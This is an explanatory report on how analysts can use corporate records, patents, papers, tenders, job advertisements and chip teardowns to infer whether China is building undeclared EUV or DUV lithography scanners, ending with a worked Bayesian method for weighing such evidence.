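Employers leave records even if insiders never talk. Chinese companies must register their owners and addresses, institutes publish papers and apply for patents, and public bodies post many of their purchases online. In July 2026, Reuters used company records to follow up a tip about an obscure scanner maker.

### How Reuters identified Aishengna

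The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. A day later, Potkin (2026) identified it for Reuters as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The table shows the source of each part of her story, based on the full version in The Straits Times.

| Finding | Basis | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| The company's name | One unnamed source | Something to search for |
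| Set up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in registered capital | Corporate records | Age and rough size |
| Two owners, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust | Corporate records | State ownership, as The Information had reported |
| An address shared with Yuliangsheng | Corporate and recruitment records | A link to a known scanner developer |
| No website | Presumably a web search | A weak sign of secrecy |
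| Teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | The same source | An explanation for the shared address |
| Production under way, more testing needed | The same source | The most important claim |

Potkin needed the source to identify the company, because Shanghai has a huge number of companies and a registry entry need not mention scanners. With the name, anyone could look the company up. VietTimes' *Công ty bí ẩn của Trung Quốc bắt đầu sản xuất máy* credits the registry details to Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese companies. The registered capital is 140 times what the light source start-up EUVIC Optics raised in November 2026, so the owners evidently expected an expensive project, though shareholders can take years to pay the capital they have promised.

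The shared address is the most useful record because it tests the source's claim that Aishengna had absorbed Yuliangsheng's team. As an illustration, if the chance of a shared address were 90% for a company that had absorbed the team and 1% for an unrelated technology company renting in the same business park, the likelihood ratio would be 90. That would be strong evidence that the two companies are connected. It would be little evidence that production had begun, since the teams would share an address whether or not their machine worked. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's name still rests on a single anonymous source.

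Someone who followed company records closely might have learned of Yuliangsheng's role earlier. In January 2026, TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* relayed a report by the data firm ICRANK that SMEE was reorganising and had moved its front-end lithography business, which makes machines for printing the chips themselves, to Yuliangsheng. This supports part of what Reuters' source said six months later. SMEE still exhibited a model of a dry scanner in November, so it may have moved only some of the business. The Next Web's *China's homegrown DUV chip tool now has a name* notes that earlier coverage had also pointed to Yuliangsheng.

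The next step would have been to list every company at Yuliangsheng's address. The American blacklist entry for Yuliangsheng, republished on the site OpenSanctions, gives an alias, UEASCEND, and a building at 500 Mindong Road in Pudong. Reuters didn't print the address it had matched, and companies often use several addresses, so a search at Mindong Road might not have found Aishengna.

### Patents

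The Chinese patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* copies Tianyancha's entry for an SMEE application on an EUV light source and lithography equipment. SMEE filed it on 9 March 2023, and it was published on 10 September 2024, 18 months and a day later. Because of this delay, UBS would have seen few applications filed after March 2025 when it compared China's patents with ASML's in September 2026.

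By December 2026, an analyst can see most patent applications filed up to June 2025. The Shenzhen team finished its EUV prototype in early 2025, so any ordinary patent applications it filed while building the machine should now be public. But Chinese law allows secret patents for inventions that affect national security, which are never published.

News reports often confuse a patent application's filing date with its publication date. The China Project's *Beijing wants its own EUV light source* (2023) says that Huawei filed an EUV patent in November 2022. DIGITIMES gives the number of a Huawei application as 202110524685X, and the first four digits of a Chinese application number are the year of filing. If both articles describe the same application, Huawei filed it in 2021 and the patent office published it in November 2022, so Huawei's engineers were working on EUV about a year and a half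 earlier than the first article suggests.

Classification codes help to find patents but are weak evidence of what the owner is building. The international code G03F 7/20 covers exposing a light-sensitive material and the equipment for doing it. *Apparatus and method for generating extreme ultraviolet radiation* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a patent owned by the chipmaker TSMC, has this code. So does *Apparatus for Generating Extreme Ultraviolet Light and Lithography Apparatus Including the Same* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2022), an application by Samsung. Both firms buy their EUV scanners from ASML and have good reason to patent improvements to them. SMEE's application, which has a similar title, is better evidence because SMEE makes scanners and China has no EUV machines to improve. But it shows only that its six named inventors had an idea, not that SMEE is building the machine.

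Patents covering many parts of a scanner would be stronger evidence than a single patent. A company that wants to build a whole scanner needs mirrors, stages, a vacuum system and software to make them work together, while a laser laboratory needs none of these. An analyst could list the parts that each applicant and its affiliates have patented and watch for patents on the missing ones. According to The China Project, a September 2022 report by the Chinese patent office found that the country had not yet developed the gases, light collectors, amplifiers and magnetic field technology for a commercially viable EUV source.

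Lin Nan's group in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, according to a Reuters count cited in TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The filings show that the group is active and works openly, but not that it has built a scanner or has a link to Shenzhen. Asia Times notes that no public information formally ties Lin to the Huawei project. If he were central to it, the state would probably have stopped the filings, so the patents are weak evidence that he is not.

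Counting patents by inventor can also mislead. Patent Leaderboard's *Nan Lin* lists a US patent that ASML received in September 2025 for a measuring instrument. If this is the same Nan Lin, ASML was still receiving patents under his name four years after he left the company. It would also suggest that he worked on light for measuring chips, which needs much less power than light for printing them.

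Xataka's *No es trampa, es ingeniería* relays a Chinese columnist's view that the group's solid-state laser and solid tin target avoid more than 2,000 ASML patents, though she concedes that the approach will not threaten ASML soon. ASML would have to find a machine before it could sue, so its patents matter to a company that hopes to sell scanners openly but not to a state that hides them. A design that avoids patents therefore points slightly towards a commercial plan. But the group may prefer these lasers because they are smaller and waste less electricity, the reasons it gives in its paper.

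### Papers

*1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究* (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025) has been cited as a breakthrough in many news stories. The researchers fired 5.8-nanosecond laser pulses at solid tin, moving it so that each pulse hit a fresh spot. They measured conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that comes out as light within 1% of 13.5 nanometres. As they raised the laser's intensity, the efficiency rose to a peak of 3.42% and then fell. Their detector was calibrated at China's national synchrotron laboratory, so the number is probably sound.

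zhangxinyue sets the 3.42% against the 5.5% that commercial machines need and reports that the team thinks its system could approach 6%. The paper is more modest. It takes the figure of 6% from the results of a Dutch group, whose tin plasma emitted about 13% of its EUV energy at the useful wavelengths. The conversion efficiency can't exceed about half that share. The Shanghai group's best share was 7.56%, which would limit it to about 3.8% unless it can make the plasma's light purer. It also cites higher efficiencies elsewhere, 4.9% in Florida in 2007 and 4.7% in Japan in 2024.

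The paper gives no average power, which matters more for printing chips. Lamp-pumped lasers like this one typically fire about ten times a second. At that rate, pulses of 0.6 joules, the laser's maximum, would yield only 0.2 watts of EUV light, whereas ASML's sources deliver hundreds of watts to the optics. The researchers expect a kilowatt laser to produce a few watts, enough for exposure tests and mask inspection. A solid target also avoids the difficulty of hitting 50,000 tin droplets a second. Asia Times wrongly reported that the group had used droplets.

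Papers that report printed patterns should give the field size, the dose, the number of wafers exposed and how well two layers lined up. If a paper shows sharp lines but gives none of these, a small laboratory tool could have printed the lines. Asia Times reports that Chinese media credit a group at Harbin Institute of Technology with about 100 watts from an electric-discharge source. Nobody can compare that source with ASML's without knowing where the group measured the power and how long the source ran.

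A scientist's publication list shows how much they usually publish, which makes a sudden stop easier to spot. Beihang University, which Lin joined in October 2025, lists at least five of his papers from 2025, so a year with none would stand out. But a gap could also result from his recent job change or from the university not updating the page.

*Research progress on infrared laser driven extreme ultraviolet lithography source* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a review from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Beijing, shows that open writing on the subject continues. However, a group could keep publishing reviews like this one after its own measurements became secret. The absence of new measurements could become noticeable fairly quickly, because papers can be published soon after submission. The Shanghai paper went online six weeks after the journal received it.

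### Tenders and contracts

Chinese public bodies post tenders, contracts and sometimes acceptance notices, which confirm that the equipment arrived and passed its tests. *8 英寸晶圆级高密度集成器件高通量缺陷检测设备的合同*, Shanghai University's contract with a small local supplier, is typical. It covers an LR800 Pro, which finds defects on eight-inch wafers, for 852,160 yuan, and a thin-film deposition machine for 396,800 yuan. It names the makers and requires delivery within 30 days.

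These details rule out the purchase as a sign of a scanner. The most advanced fabs use twelve-inch wafers, and their inspection machines cost millions of dollars, whereas this one cost about $120,000. Delivery within a month suggests a standard product. A university would buy such equipment for teaching and research.

Suppose the same form named an optics institute as the buyer and listed a coating chamber for mirrors 45 centimetres wide, with delivery in a year. The size would fit an EUV mirror, and the long wait would suggest a custom order. The analyst should then look for an acceptance notice, which might include test results for the evenness of the coating, and search the buyer's other contracts for matching purchases, such as low-expansion glass or an ion-beam polishing machine. An order for a second chamber a year later would suggest that the first one worked.

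Tender searches have to use Chinese terms, such as 极紫外 (extreme ultraviolet), 光刻 (lithography), 多层膜 (multilayer film) and 工件台 (wafer stage). They will miss many purchases, because China's procurement law exempts those that involve state secrets, and private companies such as Huawei don't have to post theirs. An institute can also ask a company to buy for it. Finding no suspicious contract is therefore very weak evidence that no programme exists.

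### Job advertisements and industry fairs

A job advertisement gives an address, a speciality and a date, so it can place a team at a site. Recruitment records helped Reuters connect Aishengna with Yuliangsheng. In November 2023, Lin treated the hiring of experts as a sign that China was developing EUV in the DIGITIMES article *Recent activities of SMEE and CIOMP show EUV development efforts progressing* (CIOMP is the Changchun Institute). But an employer can advertise for engineers years before it has a machine.

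Exhibitors at industry fairs choose what visitors see, so an analyst should record whether a machine was running or was only a model or rendering, and ask staff which customers have bought one. Staff can be more informative than the exhibit. At the Shanghai fair in October 2026, for example, Langdao Silex's staff mentioned blocked imports.

### Claims that serve another purpose

The two South Korean professors who spoke to Jo after that fair saw such publicity partly as an attempt to weaken export controls. Kim Hyung-joon added that the publicity can attract funds and raise the country's technological profile. ASML's chief executive also has a motive to play down rivals. The Tribune reports that he told investors people had been predicting a Chinese competitor for decades.

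If the professors are right, a developer would announce a prototype whether or not it was close to a working machine, so the announcement does little to show how close it is. Vague statements are no more helpful. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in autumn 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. After Reuters reported the Shenzhen prototype, a Global Times commentary mocked the agency's anxiety but did not deny that the laboratory existed, Asia Times noted. A state newspaper would probably avoid the question whether or not the laboratory existed.

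Some misleading claims, such as the rumour of a giant EUV machine in Xiong'an, have no clear author. Asia Times described similar viral articles and videos about a "lithographic cannon", a storage ring proposed by Tsinghua University that would supposedly outshine ASML's light source several times over.

Carelessness also distorts claims. The summary of *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (Griessel, 2026) calls Aishengna the only manufacturer capable of making EUV machines, although Reuters' source had described DUV machines. The Straits Times wrote that Aishengna's machines were in mass production, while *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) described "limited production". An analyst should go back to the first report of a claim and ignore anything later versions add without a new source.

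### Three tests for a working machine

A claim that a lithography machine works is more credible if someone other than the maker has measured its speed, alignment accuracy and running time, if a named customer confirms that the machine is in its fab, and if that customer orders more. Repeat orders are the strongest evidence of the three, because a fab that has run a machine for a year knows its faults. But the government could press a state-owned fab to order more, so it also matters whether the fab uses the machines to make chips it sells.

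| Claim | Independent numbers | Customers | Repeat orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's light source | Partly, for efficiency only | None | None |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | None public | None | None |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner | None public | SMIC, testing it according to press sources | None reported |
| Aishengna's immersion scanner | None public | SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, as planned buyers | Only production plans |

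A company that wants outside investors publishes much more than one that doesn't. HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, has a 2026 draft prospectus from a Chinese maker of machines that write circuit patterns without a mask. The company reports nine customers in chip packaging and 15% of the world market for one type of circuit-board machine. Aishengna, which has two state owners, does not need to publish anything similar.

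These tests can confirm that a machine exists but can't rule one out. The Shenzhen prototype probably exists, though it fails all three. Customers may also stay silent for commercial reasons, as SMIC has.

### Losing access to the records

Outsiders can see less of this material than they could a few years ago. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest database of academic work, cut foreign universities off from its dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, company databases such as Wind and Qichacha restricted what foreign users could see. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks had prompted the restrictions by using open Chinese data to study sensitive subjects. In July 2023 a revised counter-espionage law broadened the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security. Asking a colleague in China to download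 a scanner maker's company records could therefore put them at risk.

Some access remains. Reuters could still look up Aishengna's owners in July 2026. Patents are the hardest records to withdraw, because patent offices exchange published documents and foreign databases keep copies. Papers in international journals are also safe. Tenders and company entries are the easiest to lose, so an inspectorate should save dated copies now, even for companies that nobody yet suspects.

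Losing access also makes an empty search weaker evidence that there is no secret programme. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search would once have found a record of an existing programme 60% of the time, and now would 20% of the time. If a search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing used to have a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which cut the odds of a programme by more than half. The ratio is now 0.8, which cuts them by only a fifth.

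## Examining chips to infer the lithography that made them

Even if a government blocks foreigners' access to company databases, it cannot easily stop them from buying a phone and examining its chips. In a teardown, analysts take a chip out of a product, cut it open and measure its parts. From the measurements, they can tell how the fab divided its patterns between exposures, and sometimes whether it used EUV light, but they learn much less about who built the scanner.

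### From the shop to the microscope

Analysts first buy the product, preferably several copies from different batches, and note the purchase date and any codes on the chip packages. In many phones the memory sits on top of the processor, so the laboratory heats the solder to lift the memory off. It then dissolves the processor's packaging in hot acid and photographs the bare silicon, or die. The photograph shows the die's size and layout, and sometimes markings from the designer or the fab. In 2023, TechInsights used features like these to identify SMIC as the maker of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, and published its first findings after about 24 hours of work.

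Light microscopes cannot resolve the smallest parts, so the laboratory uses electron microscopes. It can polish the die down one layer at a time and look at each layer from above. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, TechInsights polished down a Kirin 9030, Huawei's 2025 phone processor, to examine its transistors. The laboratory can also cut out a slice less than 100 nanometres thick and send an electron beam through it, which gives the sharpest images.

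Two slices through the chip, at right angles to each other, show most of the relevant features. In these transistors, current runs along fins, thin upright ridges of silicon, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. Layers of wires above, numbered from M0 upwards, connect the transistors. The wires in each layer usually run at right angles to those in the layer below, so a slice across the fins cuts across the M0 and M2 wires, and a slice across the gates cuts across M1 and M3.

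The analyst then measures the pitch, the distance from one fin, gate or wire to the next. Measuring across ten wires and dividing by ten reduces the effect of errors at the edges, and the analyst calibrates the microscope against the known spacing of silicon atoms. Pitches are more reliable than process names. Chris Mack, co-founder of the measurement company Fractilia, said in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that terms like "the five nanometer node" have almost no meaning.

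The location of the slice also affects what can be inferred from it. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's teardown of a Kirin 9030. One slice, meant for the graphics processor, showed unusual rows of three and five fins, and X-ray measurements of its elements revealed that it had cut through a neighbouring memory block. The accident was useful because the fins in the processor cores alone fitted two explanations, while only one simple explanation fitted the memory as well: SMIC had printed lines 128 nanometres apart and halved the spacing twice, to 32.

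### The tightest pitch for each method

The table shows the results of the resolution formula, k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture, for each kind of scanner, with k₁ at its limit of 0.25. The formula gives the half-pitch, and the pitch is twice that. A fab can halve the pitch by growing a film on the sides of each printed line and then removing the line, and it can do this twice.

| Method | Smallest half-pitch, in nm | Smallest pitch | Pitch in practice |
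|---|---|---|---|
| One immersion exposure | 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 | 71 nm | 76 to 80 nm |
| Immersion, spacing halved once | 35.7 / 2 = 17.9 | 36 nm | 38 to 40 nm |
| Immersion, spacing halved twice | 35.7 / 4 = 8.9 | 18 nm | About 20 nm at best |
| One EUV exposure, aperture 0.33 | 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 | 20 nm | 26 to 30 nm |
| One EUV exposure, aperture 0.55 | 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 6.1 | 12 nm | About 16 nm |

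The last row is for ASML's newest EUV machines. The practical figures are approximate, and alignment errors often keep a fab from reaching the optical limit.

A fab could produce a pitch between about 26 and 40 nanometres with either a single EUV exposure or immersion lithography with the spacing halved twice. A pitch in that range therefore doesn't prove that the fab used EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured an M0 pitch of 32.5 nanometres on SMIC's N+3 process, while the Panther Lake processors that Intel makes with EUV have an M0 pitch of 36 nanometres. A pitch well below 20 nanometres would be much harder to explain without EUV.

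### What the methods leave behind

Halving the pitch usually leaves the spacing slightly uneven. To make wires 20 nanometres wide with 20-nanometre gaps, a fab can print lines 20 nanometres wide at a pitch of 80, grow a 20-nanometre film on each side of every line, and then remove the lines. This leaves 20-nanometre gaps both where the lines stood and between neighbouring pairs of films. If the lines come out 22 nanometres wide instead, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18. Fabs often put insulation where the films are and fill the gaps with metal, so the wires alternate in width. Halving the pitch twice gives a more complicated pattern that repeats every four wires.

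Splitting the layer between two masks also leaves uneven gaps, but here the cause is misalignment between the two exposures. If the second exposure lands two nanometres to one side, the gap on that side of each line it prints shrinks by two nanometres and the gap on the other side grows by the same amount. The misalignment varies from one exposure to the next, so it should differ between chips from different parts of a wafer.

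The film method also restricts the shapes a designer can use. The film wraps around the end of each printed line and forms a closed loop, so the fab needs a separate exposure to cut the loops apart. Wires then run in one direction, and cuts in neighbouring wires tend to line up. A single EUV exposure can print bends and different widths. A bent wire in a layer with a 35-nanometre pitch would be strong evidence of EUV, but straight wires are only weak evidence against it, because fabs with EUV often use them too.

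The positions of small features could be a better test. An analyst could polish a chip down to a layer of contact holes and measure the positions of several hundred of them. If the fab printed the holes with three masks, the holes should fall into three groups, each shifted by its own small amount. A single exposure should leave one group with only random scatter.

EUV also makes the edges of a pattern rougher, because it uses fewer photons. Each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometre photon, so the same dose delivers a fourteenth as many. The random variation in their number, relative to the average, is therefore about 3.8 times as large (the square root of 14). A fab can reduce the roughness with a higher dose, but this slows the scanner and, as Mack pointed out, raises the cost. The two edges of a single-exposure line also vary independently, whereas a film of even thickness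 produces edges that vary together. But etching smooths both kinds of edge, and a thin slice shows a wire at only one point, so an analyst needs to image long stretches of wire from above.

### What the SMIC chips show

TechInsights first identified a seven-nanometre-class SMIC process, called N+1, in a Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, reports that its fins, gates and wires were further apart than in comparable processes elsewhere. In 2023 TechInsights examined the Kirin 9000S from the Mate 60 Pro. It measured the die at 107 square millimetres and found features finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but larger than those of five-nanometre chips. It used the pitches of gates, fins and lower wires to place this second-generation process, called N+2, in the seven-nanometre class.

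In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified a third generation in the Kirin 9030 and described it as close to a five-nanometre process, though significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's. The public announcement gave no pitches. TechInsights sells the details to subscribers. According to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, they include a reconstruction of the full set of masks and the patterning method at each layer.

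Ahmad and Wagner published their own measurements in June 2026. For comparison, they also cut open a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for some layers. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the methods for gates and M3 are inferred from the pitch limits.

| Pitch, in nm | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | Probable method on N+3 |
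|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | Not given | 32 | 34 | Spacing halved twice |
| Gates | 63 | 57 | 57 | Halved once |
| M0 wires | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | Halved twice |
| M1 wires | 42 | 38 | 57 | Halved once |
| M2 wires | 42 | 40 | 40 | Halved once |
| M3 wires | 44 | 44 | 40 | Halved once |
| M4 to M6 wires | Not given | 80 to 82 | Not given | One exposure |

The measured gate pitch is 9.5% smaller than N+2's, contrary to Tom's Hardware's early reading of the TechInsights findings, which was that the spacing of fins and gates had barely changed.

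The table fits DUV well, because M1 and M2 are at the limit of what DUV can make by halving the spacing once, and M4 to M6 are at the limit of what it can make in one exposure. The M0 wires also vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which Ahmad and Wagner consider consistent with halving the spacing twice. A fab with EUV would have little reason to halve the spacing twice at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

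But a single EUV exposure could also print every pitch in the table. The Helio G99 was made on a process known to use EUV, yet Ahmad and Wagner could not assign any of its layers to EUV. They write that their slices distinguish double from quadruple patterning, "not lithography wavelength". TSMC kept roughly the same pitches when it developed N6 from an older DUV process and moved some layers to EUV. If SMIC did the same on N+3 with a hidden EUV scanner, similar slices might not reveal it.

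The case that SMIC used only DUV therefore depends partly on information that doesn't come from the chips. TechInsights' public pages on the Kirin 9000S do not explain how it excluded EUV, and Clarke's article on N+1 reasons that SMIC had to rely on DUV because export controls denied it EUV machines. That reasoning is sensible for judging how good SMIC's engineers are, but it is circular as evidence against a secret Chinese EUV scanner, because it assumes that SMIC could not have got one within China.

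### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei's newest processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is harder to interpret. It went on sale in September 2026 and consists of two dies bonded together. Huawei has not named the process, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (Amir, 2026) reports a claim about the chip's parts, not the machines that made it, and notes that SMIC still relies on ASML's immersion scanners.

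The chip analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies on 30 September. ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* gives each die as 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, one mostly for computing and the other for memory. A social media user concluded from the photographs that SMIC had made the computing die on N+3 and the memory die on N+2. This inference is plausible, but it cannot replace measured pitches because such photographs show blocks of circuits and cannot resolve individual wires. If it is right, an analyst who cut open only one die would misjudge the process used for the other.

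Stacking also makes transistor density a poor sign of EUV. Huawei says the 9050 Pro has about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in its predecessor, but it divides the transistors in both dies by the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner, using a standard measure based on common circuits, put SMIC's N+3 at 113 million. They calculate that SMIC could reach 138 million with more aggressive DUV patterning and 164 million if it also moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million, which Ahmad and Wagner think would require a third layer of transistors, some use of EUV or much denser DUV patterning. Analysts would have to measure the chip's pitches to tell which one Huawei had chosen.

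### Where a fab would use EUV first

Cost can help identify which layers to examine. In October 2026, Mack recalled to Tom's Hardware the industry's rule of thumb from when EUV arrived: three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, so EUV was cheaper when one exposure replaced four.

Suppose a chip has 12 critical layers. If each layer takes four immersion exposures, the 48 exposures cost as much as 16 EUV exposures, so switching to 12 EUV exposures, one per layer, saves 25%. If each layer takes only two immersion exposures, the 24 exposures cost as much as eight EUV exposures, so switching costs 50% more. A fab trying to limit costs would therefore move only its most heavily patterned layers to EUV. On N+3, these are probably M0, its cuts and the contact holes around it, since the lines, cuts and connections all need separate exposures.

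Mack's rule assumes that the EUV scanner performs as well as ASML's. A Chinese machine that exposed ten wafers an hour would cost far more per exposure, so a fab would have no financial reason to use it on chips for sale. The fab might still use it to gain experience or improve yield. Mack noted that every extra exposure adds alignment error, which lowers yield or forces designers to leave more room and make bigger dies. The state has also tolerated high costs before. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute cite an estimate that SMIC's five-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's.

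Mack doubts that a three-nanometre or two-nanometre process would be economically viable without EUV. A Chinese chip with wires as fine as those processes produce, sold in millions, would therefore be a reason to suspect EUV, though a subsidised fab might still make one with DUV. Memory chips would be weaker evidence because, according to Mack, Micron used DUV alone to make memory that competed with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which used EUV for many layers.

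### Telling one immersion scanner from another

None of these measurements can distinguish a chip made on an ASML immersion scanner from one made on a Chinese immersion scanner. Both scanners print with the same wavelength of light and can use the same masks, and the etching and film-growing machines used afterward do not depend on who made the scanner. An ordinary teardown of a chip made with immersion DUV therefore provides almost no evidence about which of the two was used.

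Each scanner makes small errors of its own, which might help identify it. Every lens distorts the image slightly, in a pattern that repeats in each field it prints, and every wafer stage tends to misalign layers in its own way. Fabs routinely measure these errors on wafers during production so that they can match one scanner to another. It is still an open question whether anyone could recover them from a finished chip and use them to identify an unknown scanner.

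*Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes identifying individual optical chips by their tiny manufacturing variations. For instance, a pillar slightly wider than intended responds to a different wavelength of light. Buyers could use these fingerprints to detect counterfeits, but the method is designed to distinguish one chip from another, not to identify the scanner.

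Recovering a scanner's fingerprint would be much harder. A field can hold six dies the size of the Kirin 9050 Pro's, so each chip records only part of the lens's distortion, and the analyst would have to work out which of the six positions it came from. Errors in the mask also repeat in every field, and look just like errors in the lens unless the same mask has been used on another scanner. The analyst would also have to average out random variation. As an invented example, suppose that two scanners differ by 1.5 nanometres in how they place one layer over another, and that the placement varies randomly by 2 nanometres from chip to chip. An average over 16 chips from the same position would have an error of half a nanometre, small enough to reveal the difference, but the analyst would have to section all 16 chips and they would all have to come from one scanner.

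A distinctive lens pattern might not show that a Chinese company made the scanner, because Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain Zeiss lenses. Alignment marks, the small gratings that a scanner uses to find its position on a wafer, are another possible clue, since scanner makers have used different designs. But fabs print most of these marks in the narrow lanes between chips, which are destroyed when the wafer is sawn into chips, and a Chinese scanner used on the same wafers as ASML machines would probably need to read the same marks.

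An agreement could make fingerprinting more practical by letting inspectors print a wafer on every declared scanner, using the same test mask, and keep the wafers as references. They would need to repeat this after major repairs, because a new lens or stage would change the fingerprint. A chip that matched none of the references would warrant further investigation, though heat, wear and ordinary adjustments could also cause a mismatch.

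### Chips that arrive late or never reach a shop

The Kirin 9030 shows how long this evidence takes to appear. One of the phones that SemiAnalysis bought contained memory packaged in early November 2025. TechInsights confirmed the process on 11 December and issued a fuller report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), in March. SemiAnalysis published its pitch measurements in June. If SMIC started processing the wafers about three months before the phones went on sale in November, these first detailed public measurements came about ten months after the first exposures.

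Test chips exist even earlier. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) quotes a Huawei executive as saying that the 2027 Kirin chips were ready and had performed well in some tests. An undeclared scanner could have been printing such chips for a year before a foreign laboratory could buy any of them.

Some chips may never go on sale. A state that used a hidden scanner to make AI processors could install them all in its own data centres, while the chips in phones sold in shops would come from declared machines. Inspectors could ask for the right to take processors from data centres at random, but the state would have to let them in and tell them which data centres it had.

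Even chips on sale may come from several fabs. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If one in 20 chips of a given model came from a hidden EUV scanner, an analyst who bought ten at random would have a 40% chance of getting at least one of them. A 95% chance would require about 60 chips, and the analyst would have to cut each one in the right place.

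X-ray imaging might eventually make such large samples possible. Electron microscopy usually destroys the chip, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes X-ray methods that could image all the wiring layers and leave the chip intact. It quotes an earlier study that called this research promising but at an early stage. If the methods became sharp enough to show how wire widths alternate and how contact holes are grouped, inspectors could examine a processor and return it to its owner. But the images would also reveal the chip's design, which the owner would want to keep secret.

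## Weighing the evidence and asking for an inspection

A single search, such as cutting open a chip, rarely settles whether a hidden scanner exists. An analyst is more likely to have an odd glass order, a few job advertisements, a building with the right power supply and a teardown that shows nothing unusual. Simple arithmetic can combine this evidence into a judgement and help inspectors decide whether to ask for a visit.

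### From odds to a judgement

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change them:

prior odds × likelihood ratios = posterior odds

The prior odds are what the analyst believed before looking at the evidence, and each sign has its own likelihood ratio. The probability is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

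The analyst first has to define the question, which in this example is whether a state has an undeclared EUV programme with at least a full-field prototype. The analyst starts with a 10% probability that it does. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the programme exists | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown firm orders 20 thick blanks of low-expansion glass | 30% | 6% | 5 | 36% |
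| A run of advertisements for optics and wafer stage engineers | 40% | 10% | 4 | 69% |
| A suitable building nearby | 80% | 40% | 2 | 82% |
| A clean teardown of the state's newest phone chip | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 81% |

The four ratios multiply to 38. The teardown hardly affects the result, because a prototype would not have made chips for phones. The prior matters a lot, since an analyst who started at 1% would finish at 28% with the same evidence. Two governments can agree about every sign and still disagree about the conclusion, so it helps if each publishes its ratios separately from its prior.

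The 81% is also only the chance that the state has such a programme. If one in ten of these programmes had got as far as a production scanner, the chance that this state had a production scanner would be about 8%.

### Two signs with one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make another more likely, whether or not the firm is building a lithography machine. The glass order and the advertisements are probably not independent, because a firm that has just won a contract for satellite cameras would order glass and hire optics engineers in the same few months.

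The table implies that, of 1,000 innocent cases, 60 include such a glass order and 100 include such advertisements. If the two signs were independent, only six cases would have both. But suppose that in 42 of the 60 the buyer is a camera maker that is also hiring, and that both signs would appear in 252 of 1,000 cases with a secret programme, because a programme that buys openly tends to hire openly. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then 252 divided by 42, or 6, whereas multiplying the separate ratios gave 20.

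With the pair at 6, the four signs multiply to 11.4, and the analyst ends at 56% instead of 81%. An analyst who started at 1% ends at 10% instead of 28%. Both drops come entirely from no longer counting the camera maker twice. News reports cause the same double counting when several outlets repeat one anonymous source.

To guard against this, the analyst can ask what innocent explanation would account for the signs already on the list, and whether it would also make the new sign likely. Building a satellite camera would explain the glass and the engineers but not a steady supply of EUV resist, so an order for resist would deserve almost its full weight.

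### Screening hundreds of laboratories

An inspectorate would start by searching all the country's optics laboratories for an unusual one, rather than with a single suspicious firm. Suppose there are 500 laboratories, one of which is making mirrors for a secret scanner, and that a computer search of purchases, patents and advertisements flags that laboratory 90% of the time and each innocent one 5% of the time. The search would flag about 25 innocent laboratories, so a flagged laboratory would have only a 3.5% chance of being the one making the mirrors.

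A second, independent check could shorten the list. If it flagged 80% of guilty laboratories and 10% of innocent ones, two or three innocent laboratories would remain on the list, and the guilty one would remain 72% of the time. A laboratory on the final list would have a 22% chance of being guilty. This assumes that a secret laboratory exists. If the chance of that is only 10%, that 22% falls to about 3%.

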